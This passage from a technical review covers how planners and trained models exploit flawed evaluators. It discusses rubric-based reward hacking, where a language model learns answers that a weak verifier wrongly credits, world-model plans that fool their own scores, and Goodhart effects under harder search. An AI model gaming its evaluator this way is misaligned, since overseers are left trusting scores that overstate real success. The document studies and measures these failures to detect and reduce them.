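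This kind of shift occurred in the drawer experiments. Training with Robometer raised the wrong-object share of all failures from 17% to 34%. If Robometer's own success test passes 89% of wrong-object failures, as it did in the related experiment, these failures alone would raise its false-pass rate from about 15% to 31%.

### Panels of judge models

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how an evaluator's errors grow when training optimizes against it. They trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria such as facts the answer should mention. One model, the *training verifier*, decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share met. A separate panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus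 4.6 applied the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

Before training, the researchers compared possible verifiers with the panel's majority. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker of the two they chose, wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria and 19.8% of all scientific criteria. GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger, wrongly credited 4.8% and 5.5%.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria the verifier had newly credited since the previous check were ones that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% for medicine and from 63% to 75% for science. Since the verifier didn't change, the increase must come from the answers. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend, so a better verifier greatly reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The researchers ran each training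 setup only once.

A panel is more reliable than a single judge only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each pass 10% of failures, and a plan needs all three votes. Only 0.1% of failures get through if the judges' mistakes are independent, but 10% do if they all make the same mistakes. In this study, each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on at least 95% of criteria, which doesn't establish that they were right. On separate answers labeled by medical and scientific experts, the members scored about 80 out of 100 on a measure of agreement with the labels, roughly as well as human experts agree with one another.

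Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the panel and the verifiers may share weaknesses. The two verifiers made nearly the same mix of mistakes, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many as GPT-OSS-120B. For about a third of the wrongly credited criteria, the verifier accepted an answer that met only some of the criterion's several parts. The categories of mistakes rely partly on GPT-5.4, which was also on the panel, so they aren't an independent check either.

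Even a panel that applies a rubric correctly can give the wrong verdict if the rubric is incomplete. The researchers had the three panel models compare medical answers from before and after training with the stronger verifier. The models chose the trained version on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but chose the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers had gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and little of it penalized errors or padding. The criteria of the success evaluator that passed the robot brushing past a person were incomplete in the same way.

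### How an evaluator loses its independence

An evaluator becomes part of the score when a planner trains on its outputs or uses them to filter plans. Plans that fool the evaluator are then favored, which makes the covariance in the formula positive. In the drawer runs that Luo and colleagues trained on true completion, the success rate is close to what the training optimized. The count of wrong-object failures is still an independent check on these runs, because the reward depended only on the middle drawer.

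Designers can also make an evaluator less independent by using it to choose among versions of a planner, even if the planner has no access to it. Suppose they build 20 versions, all with a true success rate of 40%, and test each in 100 trials. The standard error of each result is about 5 points, and the best of 20 results is on average 1.87 standard errors too high, so the winning version appears to succeed about 49% of the time. This is the optimizer's curse again, applied to versions of the planner instead of plans. New trials of the winner would correct this error because it comes from chance. If a version won because the evaluator counted some of its failures as successes, new trials wouldn't correct that, because the evaluator would make the same mistake again.

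Jia and colleagues dealt with the first problem by testing their method on 168 new tasks. They had discovered on one group of Metaworld tasks that a robot did well when it executed the average of several similar demonstrations, and from then on they used that group only for development.

To deal with the second problem, designers need another evaluator with different weaknesses. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested their medical models on HealthBench, a benchmark with physician-written rubrics that was not used in training. With the weaker verifier, the HealthBench score peaked after 200 training steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, but nothing in the verifier's own reward indicated that training should stop. A language model grades the HealthBench answers too, so the benchmark could still share some of the panel's mistakes.

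## Testing a score by executing the plans it ranked

Even an independent evaluator measures only how often the whole planner succeeds. A planner that scores plans poorly can still succeed often if its search produces mostly good plans or if replanning corrects its mistakes. Two studies from 2026 therefore test the score separately, using simulators that can return to the same starting state repeatedly.

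### Executing the whole pool

Zhang and Li execute every plan that the planner compared and check whether the best-scored one was really a good choice. The procedure is:

1. Save the simulator's state at the start of an episode.
2. Run one search, and keep the candidates from its last round together with their predicted costs.
3. Return the simulator to the saved state, execute one candidate to its end, and record its true cost. Do this for every candidate.
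4. Compare the true cost of the best-scored candidate with the lowest and the average true cost in the pool.
5. Repeat for many episodes.

For episode $i$, let $J_i^{\text{top}}$ be the true cost of the best-scored candidate, $J_i^{\min}$ the lowest true cost in the pool, and $\bar{J}_i$ the average. The *regret* of the choice is $J_i^{\text{top}} - J_i^{\min}$. A random choice would have an average regret of $\bar{J}_i - J_i^{\min}$. *Normalized regret* adds up both quantities over all episodes and divides the first by the second:

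$$NR = \frac{\sum_i \left(J_i^{\text{top}} - J_i^{\min}\right)}{\sum_i \left(\bar{J}_i - J_i^{\min}\right)}$$

It is 0 if the best-scored candidate is always the best one, and 1 if choosing by score is no better than choosing at random. *Coverage* is the share of episodes in which at least one candidate succeeds, meaning its true cost is below 1.

Here is an invented example with three episodes and four candidates in each:

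| Episode | True costs, from best-scored to worst-scored | Regret of the choice | Average regret of a random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5, 0.5, 2.0, 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.8, 1.2, 3.0, 3.0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| C | 3.0, 2.0, 2.5, 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The normalized regret is 2.0/3.7, or 0.54. Coverage is 67% because the pools of A and B each contain one success and the pool of C contains none. The best-scored candidate succeeds only in B. A better ranking would have made A succeed, but no ranking could have helped in C.

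Normalized regret can be low even when the robot fails. In the earlier example of the robot carrying a cup, the four plans had true costs of 0.5, 0.5, 5 and 100, and the distance score ranked the plan with a true cost of 5 first. Its regret is 4.5 and that of a random choice is 26, so the normalized regret is only 0.17. The plan that stays still has such a high true cost that it raises the regret of a random choice, which makes any other plan look good by comparison. Zhang and Li therefore count successes as well.

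They tested the published JEPA-WM and DINO-WM models without retraining them, on 144 episodes per task. The small search ran 5 rounds of 64 candidates. The released search used the models' published settings of 30 rounds of 300 candidates. The table shows the JEPA-WM results as percentages of episodes. The DINO-WM results were similar.

| Task and search | Coverage | Best-scored candidate succeeds | Random candidate succeeds | Planner succeeds with one plan | Planner succeeds with replanning |
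|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, small | 90.3 | 56.2 | 34.0 | 61.8 | 89.6 |
| PointMaze, released | 91.7 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 77.1 | 91.0 |
| Push-T, small | 26.4 | 18.1 | 1.8 | 12.5 | 36.1 |
| Push-T, released | 68.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 68.1 |
| Wall, small | 36.1 | 29.9 | 3.9 | 27.1 | 54.9 |
| Wall, released | 84.0 | 74.3 | 71.7 | 73.6 | 87.5 |

On PointMaze, the small search found a successful plan in 130 of the 144 episodes, but the best-scored plan succeeded in only 81. On Push-T and Wall, the main problem was that the small search seldom found a successful plan. When it did, the best-scored plan usually succeeded.

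The planner executes the average of the last elites instead of the best-scored candidate, which can also change the result. With the small search, the average did better on PointMaze and worse on Push-T.

With the released search, the best-scored candidate plan on PointMaze succeeded about as often as a random one. In the 82 episodes where some candidates succeeded and others failed, the best-scored one succeeded 72.0% of the time and a random one 74.1%.

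The score still guided the search to a good region, although it couldn't pick out the best plans there. A random candidate from the first round of the small search succeeds in about 10% of episodes, compared with 34% for one from that search's last round and 77% for one from the last round of the released search.

The normalized regrets fit this explanation. With the small search on PointMaze, they were 0.61 for candidates from the last round and 0.39 for those from the first. They were 0.31 for both recorded action sequences and simple hand-built ones, such as holding one action throughout. By the last round, the search has already discarded the bad plans that are easy to detect by score. Testing the score on other candidates can therefore overstate how well a planner chooses among its own.

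### Bypassing the predictor and swapping the goal

Zhang and Li separate prediction errors from faults in the distance itself by recomputing the distance from the image that each candidate actually reached. On PointMaze, this reduced the normalized regret for last-round candidates from 0.61 to 0.06, so prediction errors caused nearly all of the regret. On Wall, regret fell from 0.38 to 0.25. On Push-T, it fell only from 0.58 to 0.53, so most of the regret would have remained even with perfect predictions.

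Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, make the same split for individual choices. Let $q$ be a plan's distance from success in the simulator. Let $j$ be the candidate with the lowest predicted cost, $k$ the one with the lowest cost on real images, and $m$ the one that really ends closest to success. Then

$$q_j - q_m = (q_j - q_k) + (q_k - q_m).$$

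The first part is the loss from choosing by predictions, and the second is the loss that remains with perfect predictions. The first part can be negative, because a prediction error sometimes leads to a better plan by luck.

Lu and colleagues tested six combinations of model and task. In each starting state, they executed 128 candidate plans from the last CEM round and counted the planner's choice as wrong if it ended clearly further from success than the best candidate. Scoring the plans on real images instead of predicted ones would have avoided the mistake in 28–94% of states, depending on the combination, and would not have helped in 0–20%. Prediction errors were a more common cause than the score itself in all six combinations, including DINO-WM on Push-T.

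This seems to contradict Zhang and Li's result for Push-T. One possible reason is that they took these candidates from the small search, whereas Lu and colleagues used the full one. Candidates from a full search probably end closer to the goal, where the distance between images may be more informative.

The same pool of executed plans can be used to test any number of models, because the plans' real outcomes stay the same. Lu and colleagues used this to check whether further training improves a planner's choices. In two cases, training reduced the prediction error by 23%. It also closed 57% of the gap between choosing by predictions and choosing by real images for DINO-WM on Push-T, but it didn't detectably improve the choices for LeWorldModel on a task with a cube.

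Zhang and Li's second control keeps the real images but measures their distance to the previous episode's goal. If the ranking depends on the goal, this change should make it no better than random. It did so for last-round candidates on PointMaze, Push-T and Wall, where normalized regret rose to between 1.01 and 1.33.

For hand-built candidates on Push-T, however, JEPA-WM's normalized regret was 0.38 with the wrong goal and 0.36 with the right one. Some plans, such as those that drive the pusher far away, are probably bad for almost any goal, and a pool full of them makes a score look better than it is.

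### A breakdown on Metaworld

The ranking failed on a Metaworld task where a robot arm must move its gripper to a point beyond a wall. None of the planner's last candidates reached the goal, and their normalized regret was 0.94, with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 1.02. In 26% of episodes, a recorded action sequence succeeded, but it never had the best score. Normalized regret for the recorded sequences was 1.99, so choosing by score produced about twice as much regret as choosing at random.

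The same score did well on the first-round and hand-built candidates, with normalized regrets of 0.34 and 0.25, so testing only these would have missed the problem. Much of this success again depended little on the goal. When Zhang and Li computed the score from real images, swapping the goal raised the regret only from 0.33 to 0.41 for the first-round plans and from 0.48 to 0.53 for the hand-built ones. The Metaworld results cover only JEPA-WM with the small search.

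The result on Push-T can also depend on the choice of pool. In a separate test, Zhang and Li used scripted pushes and judged each by the best moment of its execution instead of the last. The push with the best score was actually the best in 2.4% of cases, compared with 5.8% for a random ranking. Zhang and Li changed both the candidates and the criterion, so we can't tell from this test which change made the difference.

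### How search and replanning hide a poor ranking

A planner that replans can succeed often even when its score selects plans poorly. With replanning, the planner succeeded in 89.6% of PointMaze episodes with the small search and 91.0% with the released one. But the best-scored plan missed more than a third of the available successes with the small search, and it was no better than a random candidate with the released one.

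A wide search hides a poor ranking because most of its final candidates succeed, so even a random choice among them usually works. Replanning also hides a poor ranking because the robot in these tests executes only the first sixth of each plan, so a later search can make up for a bad choice.

Replanning also increases the total amount of search, so its benefit doesn't come only from new photographs. With the small search, each plan requires 320 candidates, so an episode with six plans requires 1,920. Zhang and Li therefore tested a single plan with all 1,920 candidates on Push-T. It succeeded in 70 of 144 episodes, compared with 52 for replanning and 18 for a single plan with 320 candidates. The extra search can therefore account for the whole gain on Push-T, but not on PointMaze, where replanning with 1,920 candidates did better than a single plan with 9,000.

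Zhang and Li recommend reporting the usual success rate, the success rate without replanning, and a direct measure of the ranking. All three are needed because a better ranking doesn't always lead to more successes. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) uses a smaller version of the test, which executes 64 first-round candidates in each of 30 scenes and compares the order of their predicted and real costs. The rank correlation was 0.84 for a modified LeWorldModel and about zero for the original. Another variant ranked the candidates better than the modified model, but its planner succeeded 7.8 percentage points less often.

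The less resource-intensive test also requires candidate plans with different outcomes. In harder scenes, the same number of actions moved the object by a median of only 2.6 pixels. The correlation for the modified model fell to 0.12 there because the outcomes barely differed.

### Scoring a known solution

Executing the pool can't show whether the planner would have chosen a good plan that its search never tried. With the small search on Push-T, nearly three-quarters of the pools contained no success at all. Jia and colleagues address this by scoring a plan that they already know works:

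1. Take 30 consecutive actions from a recorded demonstration, restore the state in which they began, and execute them. Use the final image as the goal. The actions are now a *known solution* to the task.
2. Run the planner from the same start towards this goal, without giving it the known solution, and record the predicted cost of every candidate.
3. If the planner's plan fails, let the world model predict the outcome of the known solution, and compute its cost with the planner's own formula.
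4. Compare this cost with the lowest cost among the candidates.

Let $a^+$ be the known solution and $\mathcal{P}$ the set of candidates. The failure is a *search failure* if

$$C(a^+) < \min_{a \in \mathcal{P}} C(a)$$

and a *scoring failure* otherwise. In one Push-T task, the known solution had a predicted cost of 0.091 and the best recorded candidate 0.33, so this was a search failure. In a Metaworld task where the arm has to open a door, the known solution had a predicted cost of 1.00, but CEM's best candidate had 0.79. The model predicted that this candidate would open the door, but in the simulator the door stayed half open. This was a scoring failure.

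Jia and colleagues applied the test to three world models in four environments. The known solutions came from the demonstrations, except on Wall, where the researchers scripted a route through the door.

| Environment | World model | Tasks | Failures | Search failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | DINO-WM | 96 | 34 | 29 |
| Push-T | JEPA-WM | 96 | 28 | 23 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 64 | 25 | 19 |
| Metaworld | DINO-WM | 112 | 67 | 0 |
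| Metaworld | JEPA-WM | 112 | 85 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | DINO-WM | 90 | 15 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | V-JEPA 2-AC | 90 | 10 | 0 |

On Push-T and Wall, most failures occurred because the search missed a plan that the planner would have chosen. On Metaworld and RoboCasa, the planner always had a candidate that it rated at least as highly as the known solution. The RoboCasa result is based on few failures, and the tasks were easy, since a robot that stood still succeeded in 69 of the 90.

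To check the labels, Jia and colleagues also executed 900 candidates for each of 64 other Push-T tasks. Ordinary CEM failed in 20 of these tasks, and they used the known solution to label 17 as search failures and 3 as scoring failures. The executed candidates included a success in all 3 tasks with scoring failures but in none of the other 17, so even a perfect ranking of these candidates would have failed in those 17.

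The labels can change with the model or the task. When Jia and colleagues reduced the numerical precision of DINO-WM's predictor on Push-T, keeping the tasks and planner the same, scoring failures rose from 22% of all failures to 91%. With the goals twice as far away, 13 of DINO-WM's 25 failures were scoring failures, while 18 of JEPA-WM's 19 were still search failures.

### Why the known solution loses on Metaworld

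A score can fail because the prediction is wrong or because the distance is a poor measure of success. On Metaworld, the AUROCs from the previous section suggest the problem is the prediction, since they were 0.94 on real outcomes and 0.54 on predicted ones. These figures pool plans from different tasks, but a planner only compares plans for the same task. When Jia and colleagues paired successful and failed plans from the same task, the successful plan had the lower cost in 98% of pairs on real images and 25% on predicted ones. The 25% is below the 50% expected from guessing because the pairs include plans that CEM had selected for their low predicted cost.

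In some pairs, both plans put the object in the right place but only one also put the robot's hand there. The cost ordered 99% of these pairs correctly when computed on real images and 34% when computed on predicted ones. It can therefore detect a misplaced hand, but the predicted images don't show the hand accurately enough.

Zhang and Li found a much worse ranking on Metaworld, even with real images. Jia and colleagues built tasks that a single plan can solve, but none of the planner's candidates reached the goal in Zhang and Li's task. When no plan can reach the goal, the cost has to measure partial progress, which it may do badly. This may not explain the whole difference, because some of Zhang and Li's recorded sequences did reach the goal.

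### What the labels prove

A search failure means that the planner would have scored a successful plan higher than everything it tried, but a larger search might still miss that plan. On Push-T, Jia and colleagues reran CEM with four times as many candidates per round, which solved 16 of the 52 tasks with search failures and 3 of the 10 with scoring failures. These shares are nearly equal, so the type of failure didn't predict whether a larger search would fix it, although ten scoring failures are too few for a firm conclusion.

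The label also doesn't prove that the planner ranked its other candidates correctly. The pool may contain a successful plan that the planner passed over, even though the known solution would have ranked above every candidate. This did not happen in any of the Push-T tasks with 900 executed candidates.

A scoring failure proves that at least one candidate had a predicted cost as low as that of a plan that works. It doesn't prove that the search found a successful plan, and the search may have missed another successful plan that the planner would have ranked first. The best-scored candidate may even succeed while the average of the elites, which the robot executes, fails. This happened in two Wall tasks, and both received the scoring label.

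Both labels depend on which solution and which candidates the researchers compare. Replacing the known solution with other successful plans rarely changed a label, and on Metaworld it would have changed one of 50. The effect of missing candidates is harder to rule out. On Wall, Jia and colleagues recorded only the last round, so a better-scoring candidate from an earlier round could turn some search failures into scoring failures.

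### Choosing between the tests

| | Executing the whole pool | Scoring a known solution |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A way to return to the same starting state for every candidate | A solution that fits within the planning horizon |
| Executions per task | One for every candidate | One for the known solution and one for the planner's plan |
| What it can find | Successful plans that the planner passed over | A good plan that the search never tried |
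| Main blind spot | Plans outside the pool | Which of the candidates would succeed |

Executing the pool takes little time in a simple simulator. Jia and colleagues ran 115,200 executions on Push-T in about eight minutes on ordinary processors. In the RoboCasa kitchen, one task with V-JEPA 2-AC took about 19 minutes, although it involved only two searches and nine resets.

Any gap in the success criterion is also a gap in both tests. Zhang and Li also take their candidates only from the first decision of each episode, so their test doesn't cover later states.

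Executing every candidate in the pool is hardly practical on a physical robot. Before each one, someone would have to put every object back in the same place, return the arm to the same posture, and restore anything the last attempt spilled or broke. With one pool of 64 candidates for each of 144 episodes, that means 9,216 executions, which would take more than 150 hours at one minute each, including the reset.

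The resets would also have to be precise. In RoboCasa, restoring the positions and velocities without reloading the whole scene moved the end point of a known solution by 1.2 centimetres. The success criterion allows 5 centimetres, so an error of this size could change the result of a close attempt. For this reason, Zhang and Li consider physical robots outside the scope of their test.

Scoring a known solution would need far fewer resets, though Jia and colleagues tried it only in simulation. A person could steer the robot through the task once, photograph the result as the goal, and put the objects back so that the planner can attempt the same task. If the attempt fails, the world model can score the recorded actions without the robot running them again. But those actions must still work after the reset. If the cup is now a centimetre to one side, the recorded grasp may miss it, and the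 actions are then no longer a known solution.

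## Testing a score by searching harder against it

Executing a pool of candidates tests a score at one level of search. Engineers can also vary how hard the planner searches and execute the plan it chooses each time. If the plans get worse while their scores improve, the search has probably started to exploit errors in the score.

### Executing the plan after every round

CEM suits this test because it produces a new plan in every round. For each problem, Tian and colleagues run one search and execute the plan from each round from the same starting state. With DINO-WM on 148 problems of the Wall task, CEM's plan succeeded in 56% after 11 rounds, 39% after the usual 30, and 28% after 60.

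The predicted cost fell throughout the 30 rounds, but the same cost, recomputed from the image that the simulator reached, rose after round 11. An engineer who watched only the predicted cost would have chosen the longer search.

The decline was smaller with LeWorldModel. On Cube, where a robot arm has to move a cube, success fell from 68% to 64%, and on TwoRoom it fell from 80% to 77%. Using 900 candidates per round instead of 300 brought no statistically significant improvement in final success, which was 45% on Wall, 59% on Cube and 76% on TwoRoom.

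Tian and colleagues cite a similar case in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019). The model in that paper predicted physical states instead of image representations, and the true return fell from round to round while the predicted return stayed high.

Replanning can hide the decline. The published replanning setup for Wall stops each search after 10 rounds, and with it CEM succeeded in 88% of the problems by its second plan. But a longer search can do harm even with replanning. In *When More Planning Hurts*, Chen (2026) took 16 partly completed Push-T episodes and gave a small learned planner 4, 8 or 12 updates for the next plan and 8 for every later one. The planner solved 9, 8 and 7 of the episodes, respectively. All the differences came from a single scene, so the experiment shows that the problem can occur but not how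 often. In that scene, with one version of LeWorldModel, 4 updates produced a plan with a predicted cost of 19.7 and the episode succeeded, while 8 updates lowered the predicted cost to 10.3 and the episode failed.

### The adversarial rate

Tian and colleagues call a plan *adversarial* if the model predicts that the plan will reach the goal but it fails when executed. The name comes from adversarial images, which attackers construct to make a classifier give the wrong label. The *adversarial rate*, $L/S$, measures how often a search ends in such a plan. Here $S$ is the number of problems that at least one round's plan solves, and $L$ is the number of these that the final plan fails to solve.

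For CEM on Wall, $S$ is 122 and $L$ is 64, so the rate is 52%. The best single round solved about 83 problems, far fewer than 122, because the plans for different problems succeeded in different rounds.

| World model | Task | Planner | Solved in some round | Lost by the final plan | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 111 | 75 | 68% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 122 | 64 | 52% |
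| LeWorldModel | Reacher | CEM | 137 | 64 | 47% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 110 | 35 | 32% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | MPPI | 151 | 25 | 17% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | CEM | 152 | 25 | 16% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 104 | 15 | 14% |
| LeWorldModel | Push-T | CEM | 178 | 15 | 8% |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | CEM | 165 | 12 | 7% |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | MPPI | 185 | 13 | 7% |
| JEPA-WM | Push-T | CEM | 48 | 3 | 6% |
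| DINO-WM | Push-T | CEM | 46 | 0 | 0% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 50 | 0 | 0% |

Seven of the thirteen combinations have a rate of at least 14%, and these seven include all three world models and both planners. DINO-WM has both the highest and the lowest rates, so a model's rate on one task is little help in predicting its rate on another. The test doesn't need many problems. When Tian and colleagues repeated it for ten of the combinations on separate sets of about 50 problems, the ten split into the same high-rate and low-rate groups as before.

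Chance can also produce a high adversarial rate. Suppose each round's plan had an independent 50% chance of success. Nearly every problem would then have a successful plan in some round, and the final plan would fail on half of them. The rate would be 50% even though longer searches did no harm. Plans from neighbouring rounds are usually similar, so this is less of a concern, but engineers should still check the success curve. On Wall the curve falls steeply, which chance can't explain.

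Tian and colleagues also compared the predicted costs of the earlier successful plan and the final failing one. The failing plan had the lower predicted cost in every problem where they could make this comparison, 61 on Wall and 21 on Cube. So CEM hadn't just replaced the successful plan with one that had a higher predicted cost.

The rate leaves out problems that the planner does not solve in any round. If an overrated plan wins in every round, the problem counts in neither $S$ nor $L$. A planner that fails this way on every problem has no adversarial rate.

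### A fault in the Wall data

Tian and colleagues traced the high rate on Wall to the training data. In the recorded images, the agent moves two units for every unit of action, but the positions stored with the images change by only one. DINO-WM learned from both, and it predicts that an action changes the agent's position by half as much as it really does. The failing plans exploit this error by using actions that are too large.

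After the researchers fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, CEM's adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5% and its success rose from 39% to 82%. Fine-tuning on the original positions hardly helped, so the improvement came from the correction. The faulty positions can't explain the losses on Cube and Reacher, which use other data.

The model's validation loss had looked normal despite the fault. In another case, when the researchers recalculated some normalization statistics in LeWorldModel's TwoRoom network, the loss fell from 0.066 to 0.012, but the adversarial rate rose slightly, from 7% to 10%.

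### Why the failing plans look normal

Recognizing an adversarial plan before executing it would take fewer resources. Tian and colleagues took problems that CEM had solved in an earlier round and tried to distinguish later plans that still succeeded from those that failed. The table gives the AUROC of each score they tried.

| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted ending to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
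| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest planned action | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

None of them exceeds 0.63. The predicted cost can't separate the plans because CEM has already lowered it for all of them. Novelty scores detect predictions unlike the training data, but the predicted endings of all but one of the failing plans on Wall, and 95% of those on Cube, were as close to the training data as real images are. A picture of an agent at its goal is realistic even when the planned actions don't lead there, so the researchers' own repair, the round-trip check, compares the planned actions with the predicted movement.

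Another remedy is to clip every action to the range found in the training data. This reduced the adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 37%, but on Cube it stayed at 16%. Only 3% of the actions on Cube were outside the range before clipping, so the model must have mispredicted sequences of individually ordinary actions. On TwoRoom, clipping reduced the rate from 7% to 1%, but success also fell from 77% to 70%, so the planner may have lost fewer solved problems because it solved fewer.

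### Searching harder against a reward model

In these tests, errors can come from both the world model and the distance score. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, isolate the reward model by planning with the true simulator instead of a learned world model. They trained reward models on choices between pairs of clips. The choices came from people or from a program that imitates a fallible person. They planned with MPPI and made it search harder by lowering its temperature, which gives the best-scored plans more weight. The table shows the true return for two simulated walkers and two Metaworld tasks.

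| Task | Labelled pairs | Gentle search | Hard search |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,000, crowd workers | 480 | 262 |
| Hopper | 2,000, crowd workers | 468 | 356 |
| Opening a drawer | 500, synthetic | 707 | 504 |
| Opening a drawer | 2,000, synthetic | 899 | 948 |
| Sliding a plate | 500, synthetic | 950 | 436 |
| Sliding a plate | 2,000, synthetic | 977 | 319 |

More labels made hard search safe for the drawer but not for the plate. One researcher labelled 300 drawer comparisons without knowing which clip was better. Excluding pairs marked "can't tell", the labels agreed with the true ranking 97.6% of the time. With these labels, the robot opened the drawer in all 20 runs under gentle search but in none when the temperature was 0.1 or lower.

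Accuracy on held-out labels doesn't predict this, because it measures the reward model on recorded behaviour. Bakshi and Bose derive what matters instead. MPPI weights plans by the same exponential formula that described training with Robometer. Let $p_\eta(\tau)$ be the weight of plan $\tau$, where $\eta$ is 1 divided by the temperature, so a larger $\eta$ means harder search. Let $\hat{J}(\tau)$ be the plan's learned return and $J(\tau)$ its true return. When $\eta$ increases slightly, the plan's weight changes at the rate $p_\eta(\tau)\,(\hat{J}(\tau) - E[\hat{J}])$. Multiplying by $J(\tau)$ and adding up over all plans gives

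$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,E_{p_\eta}[J] = \mathrm{Cov}_{p_\eta}(J, \hat{J}).$$

Searching harder improves the average true return if and only if learned and true returns are positively correlated among the plans that currently have weight. The correlation among random plans determines only how the average changes at first, when the search begins to favor plans with higher learned returns.

Suppose 90% of candidate plans fail and score 0, 9% succeed and score 1, and 1% fail but score 2. The score is excellent on unselected plans, because it ranks a random success above a random failure 99% of the time.

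| $\eta$ | Average score | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 9% |
| 2.25 | 1.00 | 32% |
| 4 | 1.81 | 14% |
| 6 | 1.98 | 2% |

Success peaks when the average score reaches 1, the score of the successful plans. After that, successful plans score below average, so further search reduces their weight. This calculation assumes that one plan is drawn at random according to the weights, whereas MPPI executes the weighted average of the plans, which may do better or worse.

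### Promised and obtained returns

A simpler test requires only one execution per plan. The engineer subtracts the return the robot obtained from the return the planner predicted. A positive difference means the prediction was too high.

In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) compared the reward a planner predicted with the reward it received on five simulated control tasks. When the planner used the true simulator as its model, it rarely overestimated its reward. With learned models it often did, though on four of the tasks the most common difference was about zero. On the fifth, the humanoid, the planner overestimated its reward at nearly every time step. It had found actions that made the predicted humanoid float in mid-air.

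In another task, a ball on a string has to land in a cup. The learned model predicted collisions between the ball and the cup when the researchers gave it fixed action sequences, but the planner found a sequence that made the predicted ball pass through the bottom of the cup. Tests on recorded actions could therefore have missed the flaw.

A positive difference can arise even when the best-scored plan is the right choice, either from the optimizer's curse or from a biased value function that adds the same amount to every plan's score. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) tests whether a planner that follows gradients exploits its model more than planners that sample. At the shortest horizon, all of them predicted scores that were 2.05 to 2.19 points too high. The paper attributes this shared overestimate to how the value function was trained,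 and finds no evidence that its combination of gradients and MPPI exploits the model more than sampling does. A difference that grows as the planner searches harder is therefore better evidence of exploitation than a large but constant one.

A small difference between predicted and real cost can also be misleading. Jia and colleagues used DINO-WM to choose from increasingly large pools of recorded action excerpts on Metaworld. As the pools grew, the predicted cost of the chosen excerpt fell from 0.80 to 0.53 and its real cost fell from 0.65 to 0.51. The final prediction was off by only 0.02, but the chosen excerpt's regret, measured in real cost, rose from 0.07 to 0.30 because the larger pools contained much better excerpts that the model didn't pick.

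The test also misses reward hacking when the same reward function calculates both the predicted and earned scores. For example, the robot that brushes past a person earns exactly the score predicted.

### Looking for reward errors before deployment

All these tests execute bad plans, which is harmless in a simulator but not around people. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, propose searching for the reward model's mistakes in imagination and having a person correct them before the robot moves. Their method is called ReQueST, short for *reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization*:

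1. Train a model of the environment on recorded behaviour.
2. Use it to construct trajectories that the current reward model rates as highly as possible.
3. Ask a person to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and retrain the reward model on the labels.
4. Repeat until the person is satisfied, and only then let a planner use the reward model.

ReQueST also constructs trajectories with very low predicted reward, trajectories on which several copies of the reward model disagree, and trajectories unlike any labelled so far. For each kind, it looks for the trajectory $\tau$ that maximizes

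$$A(\tau) + \lambda \ln p(\tau),$$

where $A$ measures the desired property, such as the total predicted reward, and $p(\tau)$ is the trajectory's probability according to the environment model. With a small $\lambda$, the search can produce scenes that make no sense to the person labelling them. With a large $\lambda$, it may never leave familiar situations.

Reddy and colleagues tested whether this corrects reward hacking in a navigation task with a goal and a trap. The first demonstrations led from the lower left up to the goal, and the reward model wrongly extrapolated that going further up and to the right was good. The trajectories with the highest predicted reward went to the upper right corner, where labels corrected the mistake. ReQueST reduced the *false-positive rate*, the share of neutral or unsafe states that the reward model classifies as good, until such errors were rare. The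 final agent never entered the trap, while agents whose reward models had learned only from behaviour in the training environment failed 75% of the time.

This test was easy because a program with access to the true reward supplied the labels, the researchers wrote the environment model by hand, and each query was a single step to any point on the map. Leaving out the reward-maximizing queries didn't hurt accuracy in this task as long as the other three kinds remained. The experiment therefore shows that the whole method can remove false positives, but not that searching for high rewards was necessary.

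Rahtz, Varma and colleagues tried ReQueST with real people and a learned model that predicts camera images in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022). The agent had to collect three apples without falling off the edge of an arena. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide training data for the environment model. One contractor then rated 500 random imagined trajectories by drawing a curve of the reward over time. Afterwards, the contractor rated 200 more that the researchers had optimized for high or low predicted reward. This second batch took only two hours.

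The finished agent collected two apples on average. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent collected all three, but fell off the edge more than 900 times during training. ReQueST caused 3 to 20 times fewer accidents, counting the contractors' own falls. Rahtz and colleagues didn't measure separately how much the optimized trajectories contributed.

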